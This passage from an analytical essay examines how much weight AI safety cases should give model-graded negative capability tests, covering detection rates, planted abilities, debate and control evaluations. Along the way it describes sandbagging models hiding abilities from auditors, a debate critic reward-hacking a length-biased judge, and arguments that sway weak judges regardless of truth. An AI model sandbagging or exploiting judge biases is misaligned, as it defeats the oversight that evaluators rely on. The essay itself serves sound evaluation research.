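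Some of the criticism is harsher than the case deserves. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Their best counterexample to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. Because the failure was an accident, it counts more against the case's broad main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, than against its argument about scheming. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, was below the $1 billion in losses that they chose as the financial threshold for severe harm. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit and for releasing its tests, and attributed the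 gaps to the state of the field.

### Sole evidence, support, screen or nothing

The weight of a model-graded negative result that stands alone depends on what the grader has to judge. If a program or a verified key determines whether each answer is correct, the result deserves about as much weight as one graded by people. Any doubts about the tasks and the elicitation still apply, as they did for the Gemini tests. If the grader has to judge free-text answers on topics where it is weaker than the model being tested, the grading adds uncertainty that usually hasn't been measured. Readers of a safety case that relies on such a result alone have to estimate the detection rate themselves.

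Using the result as supporting evidence is easier to defend. Suppose a model-graded test would catch the capability half the time and a trial with human participants would catch it 70% of the time. If both come back negative and they miss independently, a reader who started at a 30% probability that the model has the capability ends at about 7%, compared with 18% after the model-graded test alone. The trial would add much less if its participants used the same weak scaffold and the same model graded their work, because both tests could then miss the capability for the same reasons.

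*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes close to this position. The Network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* describes automated evaluation as often best used alongside manual methods and especially useful as a baseline or screening tool, with periodic human review. It also warns that deciding to automate can steer evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score automatically.

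Screening can hide a heavy reliance on negative results. If experts examine only the cases a model flags, the safety case depends on the model's judgment alone for every case it clears. Suppose developers screen 100 combinations of model and dangerous ability, and the ability is present in 30. A screen with a 50% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 18 or 19 for the experts and clears about 81, of which 15 are dangerous. A more sensitive screen might have a 90% detection rate and a 40% false alarm rate. It would flag 55 and clear 45, of which three would be dangerous. The experts would do about three times as much work, and the screen would miss one-fifth as many dangerous cases. Developers who want fewer flags will be tempted to make the screen less sensitive.

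In a stricter version of screening, a negative result never ends the inquiry. Experts use positive results to decide what to examine first, and they also test a random sample of what the screen cleared. Over time, this gives an estimate of how much the screen misses, which, if low, can justify giving its negative results more weight.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, which suggests that negative results are worthless for showing that a capability is absent. Barrett and colleagues make a narrower point, that behavioural tests of an opaque model can't on their own give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision. Neither argument shows that a negative result provides no evidence. Even a reader who knows little about a test's detection rate can learn something from a negative result. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10%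 or 90% should use 50% for a single result, which would lower a 30% probability that the model has the capability to 18%.

But repeated testing won't lower that reader's estimate much further. A second negative result from an equally sensitive test would still leave about a 16% chance that the capability exists, even if the two tests miss independently given their true miss rate. The first negative result already made it more likely that, if the capability exists, the test is bad at detecting it. Running more model-graded tests of unknown sensitivity is therefore a slow way to establish that a capability is absent, and it is slower the more the tests have in common.

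A model-graded negative result should count as support in a safety case if someone has measured how often the test detects comparable abilities, and otherwise it should be used for screening. The case for treating negative results as nearly worthless is much stronger when the concern is a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model being tested may be influencing the detection rate.

### What a safety case should disclose

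A reader can make these judgements only if developers publish the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist covers how developers report a test and does not rate the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because model reports often omit basic facts about method, which can leave readers unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited capability or poor elicitation.

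Official guidance is newer and more general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices from the US standards agency NIST, was open for comment until March 31, 2026. The international guidance builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and record each change they make to prompts and rubrics. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, including how much a negative one should count.

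| Subject of disclosure | What McCaslin and colleagues ask for | What a reader of an inability argument also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | The base model, any modifications and the grading process | What material the grader could see |
| Answer keys | How developers created the criteria and checked their quality | Whether a model wrote them, and who verified the hardest |
| Agreement with experts | Whether developers compared the grader with people or other automatic graders | The share of correct answers accepted on hard items, and the number of items |
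| Relation to the subject | No separate item | Shared developer or training data, and how often the two make the same mistakes |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards and techniques | Who or what did the eliciting, and whether scores were still rising |
| Conclusion | Results that would rule the capability in or out, and what would falsify the conclusion | The estimated detection rate and where it came from |

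A developer can meet two of the existing requirements without learning much about its grader. It can satisfy the checklist's item on agreement by comparing the grader with another model, though the two may share most of their errors. It can also use a representative sample, which suits most uses of a grader but contains almost no successes when the model being tested nearly always fails. A safety case needs a second sample, made up of correct answers to hard tasks, and should report it separately.

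Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state which measures against sandbagging they did and did not apply, how they chose their thresholds, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. They want reviewers to see representative logs. Some of this material could help attackers, particularly in biology. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Agreement rates on hard items suit this arrangement because developers can publish them without revealing the protocols behind them.

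A useful disclosure could be short. An invented example might state that the grader was the subject's predecessor, that it saw the expert rubric but no reference answer, and that it accepted 41 of 60 expert-verified answers to the hardest tasks. This puts its sensitivity on such tasks between about 56% and 79%. In the earlier test, with 100 tasks and a danger threshold of 50, a subject that truly solved 60% of the tasks would score about 34 on average if the grader's sensitivity were 56%, so a score of 40 would not be reassuring. That subject would score 25 or lower only about 4% of the time. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for weak elicitation but give no figure. Here, the grader's errors alone would justify halving the threshold to 25.

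## Evidence from outside the models

The sensitivity reported in that disclosure is meaningful only because experts had verified the 60 answers. Such anchors, which don't depend on any model's judgement, can also come from a program that checks the tested model's output, from abilities that researchers plant in a model, or from trials with people. They are expensive, and each leaves part of the problem unsolved. Debate, in which two strong models argue in front of a weaker judge, is the main proposal for reducing the number of anchors needed.

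### Exploits that run and proofs that check

A working exploit shows that the subject can produce one, however weak the tester was. Similarly, a program checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so someone who can't follow the argument can still rely on it, provided a person has confirmed that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

Checking can't prove the absence of an ability in the same way. A subject has an ability if some method gets it to do the task, so a single success is proof. Proving that it lacks the ability would require showing that no method works, and each failure counts against only the method the tester tried. The traveling salesman problem in computer science has a similar asymmetry. Given a map of a route that visits 50 cities in under 5,000 miles, anyone can confirm its length in minutes, but nobody knows a comparably short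 way to prove, in general, that no such route exists.

Failures are limited evidence even about a single method. If a subject fails 300 independent attempts with one scaffold, its success rate with that scaffold is probably below 1%. But a subject with a true rate of 0.5% would fail all 300 attempts 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰), and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

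Grading with a program removes grading error but leaves the doubts about tasks and elicitation, as in the Gemini tests that Barrett and colleagues reviewed. A model may also have written the tests that the program runs. In CodeContests+, a set of programming problems that researchers use to study model judges, a language model wrote the test cases. They are better than the original ones, but someone still has to validate them before the scores can count as independent of models.

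Running the checks costs little, but finding tasks that the model being tested hasn't already seen can be expensive, as EquiStamp's estimate for unpublished software flaws shows. For a biology protocol, the only check comparable to running a program is a laboratory test.

### Expert labels on the hardest answers

Expert labels are the obvious reference where no program can check the answer. They are most useful on correct answers to hard tasks, which are rare. To measure a grader's sensitivity of about 70% to within 10 points, evaluators need about 80 correct answers. If the subject succeeds on one hard task in ten, experts have to mark about 800 answers, which takes 400 hours at half an hour each. Model grades can't save much of this work. Even for the easier task of estimating the subject's overall score, Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the subject can cut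 the number of labels needed by half at most.

When experts disagree about an answer, evaluators can sometimes find out who is right by carrying out the disputed step with a harmless substitute. Otherwise, they can report the grader's sensitivity measured against each expert's judgements separately, which shows how much the safety case depends on the choice of expert.

Experts can also fall behind models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based, biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. An expert whom a model outperforms can still check answers against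 an established key, but is poorly placed to write the key for a new, harder question.

### Planting abilities to measure the miss rate

Of these anchors, only planted abilities can measure how often the whole pipeline misses an ability that is present. A developer takes a model with a known skill and trains a copy to hide it, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords. The developer then submits the copy for testing alongside models that lack the skill, without telling the testers which is which. Afterwards the developer counts how many hidden abilities the tests revealed and how many false alarms they raised.

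Suppose the pipeline finds 21 of 30 planted abilities and raises false alarms 5% of the time. Its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 83%. After a negative result, a reader who initially saw a 30% chance that the subject has the dangerous ability should lower that estimate to about 12%, or to between 7% and 18% allowing for the small sample. If the developer finds from the logs of the nine misses that the subject solved the task in six of them but the grader marked it wrong, the developer knows to repair the grader before trying more prompts.

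The main weakness of this method is that a planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one. A password-locked model already has the complete skill, while a natural ability may be incomplete until the model gets a debugger, a manual or a week to work. A pipeline that is good at unlocking planted abilities could therefore still miss natural ones. Researchers can also plant only skills that they know about and can score, so this method can't show whether the tests would find an attack that nobody has thought of.

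A model that hides an ability for reasons of its own might also resist discovery in ways that a model trained to respond to a password does not. Underperformance is already hard to detect when researchers have trained it into a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors could not reliably tell such models from ordinary ones.

Evaluators should therefore treat a detection rate measured on planted abilities as optimistic. If the pipeline in the example missed natural abilities twice as often as planted ones, its detection rate would be 40%, and the reader's suspicion would fall only from 30% to about 21%. Nobody knows whether doubling the miss rate is the right adjustment, but stating it lets readers substitute their own.

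The method requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, so outside testers usually need the developer's help. It also requires running the full evaluation, including any human grading, dozens of times. A developer could save money by planting abilities in an older model, but the result would be weaker evidence of how the pipeline handles the new one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

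Trials with people come closest to measuring whether a model helps someone do harm, which is what a safety case is about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent marker. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

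Nobody taught the participants what to do. They had a stocked laboratory, a list of goals and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Instruments such as cell counters and DNA sequencers measured the results, and staff assessed them without knowing which group a sample came from and without relying on any model's judgement.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from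 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had low statistical power because so few people in either group finished. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the trial had a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there was none, a reader who thought it 30% likely that the models doubled novices' odds should still think it about 22% likely after the null result. For a tripling, the same 30% would fall to about 11%. Measuring harm directly avoids the need for model graders, but a small trial can miss an effect just as a weak test can.

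Hong and colleagues had designed the trial around higher success rates. Subject experts and forecasters with strong records, surveyed beforehand, had predicted that 12% of novices without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the novices and how much the models would help. This is a reason to be cautious about experts' marks on written protocols, which are also predictions about what would happen in a laboratory.

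The results differ sharply from the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But poor elicitation may explain some of the gap. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences to people who couldn't recognise the mistake. The trial measured what these novices got out of the models after four hours of training. An attacker with more practice or better tools might get more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

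The trial's schedule included about 24,000 hours of participants' time in a biosafety laboratory. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and its result is for models from mid-2025. A developer that wanted this evidence before each release would have to delay the release by months or argue that the new model is similar enough to those in the last trial for the result to apply.

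### Debate and what it assumes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for a judge to decide questions that it could not answer alone. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the agents disagree about whether a 40-step protocol would work, the critic can point to the step it thinks would fail, and the two can narrow the dispute until the judge only has to check one claim, such as whether an enzyme survives at a given temperature.

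In a small demonstration, the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

The theory behind debate is relevant to proving that something is absent. A judge working alone can settle questions whose answers come with a short, checkable proof, like the salesman's route. Irving and colleagues showed, by analogy with complexity theory, that perfect debaters could help the same judge settle a much larger class of questions, including claims that something does not exist. In a capability test, one debater could claim that no method would get the subject to do a task. Its opponent could win by naming a method that works, which the evaluators would then run.

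This depends on the opponent looking hard for such a method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions that a safety argument built on debate would need. Debaters must not hold back winning arguments during training to avoid having them reinforced. It must not be possible for either debater to win with an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw is too hard for anybody in the debate to find. Human judgements must also be reliable enough on the narrow questions that reach them. The sketch's core claim holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform in training, so a developer who used debate to show that a model isn't sandbagging would be assuming much of what the debate is meant to establish. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch, though they are hopeful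 about improving it.

### How weaker judges fare

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens to debate and three other oversight games as the gap between overseer and opponent grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A model with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

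Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, and fitted lines relating each rating to the model's general ability. On the Elo scale, a 400-point deficit corresponds to about a 9% chance of winning. In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' hardly changed, which suggests that stronger models don't become much better at fooling a given judge.

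But the predicted success rate was still poor when the models were far apart in general ability. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of intermediate overseers, it was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games, which involved finding a hidden enemy in a group, finding backdoors in code and containing a simulated AI. Debate looks better only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never wins. The figures are extrapolations from the fitted lines, and the researchers prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to.

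Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that the size of the gap matters less than what the critic adds. In their setup, a strong model proposes an answer, a copy of it acts as the critic and agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the comparison version, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and wrong ones.

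| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

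Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. Two conditions held only in the three successful pairings: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. The tasks also suit debate unusually well because a judge can test an objection against the puzzle's examples, whereas an objection to a laboratory protocol is much harder to test.

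Adding a critic made the judges more accurate, but mostly by reducing the kind of error that matters less when arguing that a model lacks a capability. It cut the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted by 7 to 10 points, but hardly changed the share of correct answers they rejected. Suppose a subject gets half the tasks right, and the judge accepts 70% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The reported score is 45%. If a critic reduces the 20% to 12%, the judge becomes more accurate, but the reported score falls to 41%, further from the true 50%. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, since the largest shift in its verdicts was toward accepting correct answers.

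More recent experiments suggest that debate improves people's judgments more than those of weak models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Human judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a single model argue for a side chosen by the researchers did not help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. People gained more than the models, but they also had more room to improve, since the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief.

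A judge can also respond to how debaters argue instead of whether they are right. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated early impressions. The rewrites moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary debates would probably show a smaller effect. In a capability test, the worry is that a polished argument could convince the judge that a sound plan would fail.

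Something similar happened when researchers at Google DeepMind trained models to debate. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker, fixed judge provided the rewards. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A grader that behaved like this critic would make the tested model appear capable of almost nothing. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem, though it also kept the critic from explaining some objections properly.

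With the limits in place, debate helped. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training continued. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. This result matters for elicitation as well as grading, because evaluators who use reinforcement learning to draw out an ability need a reward that stays accurate during training. But the judge could solve about 66% of these problems itself, so the gap in ability between it and the model was fairly small.

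If adversarial argument confuses a weak judge, the judge may do better when the models advising it cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the stronger models work through their disagreements step by step and give the judge a consensus. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge and did slightly worse for the stronger judges. With a second pair, the results did not vary significantly with the judge's ability. The risk is that two strong models with the same blind spot will confidently agree on a mistake, and the judge will have no opponent to point it out.

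### Whether to keep repairing inability arguments

Barnett and Thiergart think better testing can't fix these arguments, because it still couldn't set an upper limit on a model's ability. They accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse, but consider it "extremely likely" that current misuse evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability. They think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs, but perhaps not better than a state with specialists and money. They would use tests to identify the latest point at which developers must act, not as the main way of ensuring safety.

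In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. He was largely right about biology. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Three months earlier, they had been saying that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Their safety cases for biological misuse came to depend on safeguards.

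OpenAI then gave up the argument for cybersecurity in 2026 with Astra. But the prediction has not come true for every threshold. OpenAI still used the argument for Astra at the AI research threshold, and Anthropic still used it for Opus 5.5 at the novel weapons threshold. Developers have tended to give up the argument at one threshold while still using it at the next.

Giving up the claim that a model can't do dangerous things doesn't end the need to prove a negative. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, told Transformer that the claim changes from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to one that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. Shlegeris's organisation was developing control evaluations, which assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and test whether a red team playing its part can succeed. If the red team fails, evaluators again have to ask whether a better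 one would have succeeded. Control evaluations do have the advantage that the developer chooses the safeguards and can add more when a test exposes a weakness, whereas it can't easily remove an ability that a model has already learned.

Chan said at the time that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such evaluations. If that is still partly true, developers have a reason to keep improving capability tests while they build better safeguards. The case against doing both is that effort is limited, and a plausible but weak argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability might persuade a developer to postpone safeguards it will soon need.

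Inability arguments remain sound for models that are plainly weaker than the best available. In 2024 Anthropic researchers called lack of capability probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe, and the same reasoning applies to a weaker model today. Evaluators can use a much stronger model to write the tasks, search for scaffolds and grade the answers, and human experts can still judge the work. Attackers would also have little reason to choose the weaker model if a better one is available with similar safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart concede that sophisticated attackers may be less of a concern while a model doesn't significantly exceed human abilities, because they may find it easier to pursue their goals directly, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper.

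How much weaker a model has to be depends on who has access to it. If its weights are public, the margin has to allow for gains from scaffolds and training methods that don't exist yet. The model also has to be weaker in the field that the safety case covers. A model that scores below the leading models on general tests could still outperform them in biology if its developer had trained it on large amounts of genomic data.
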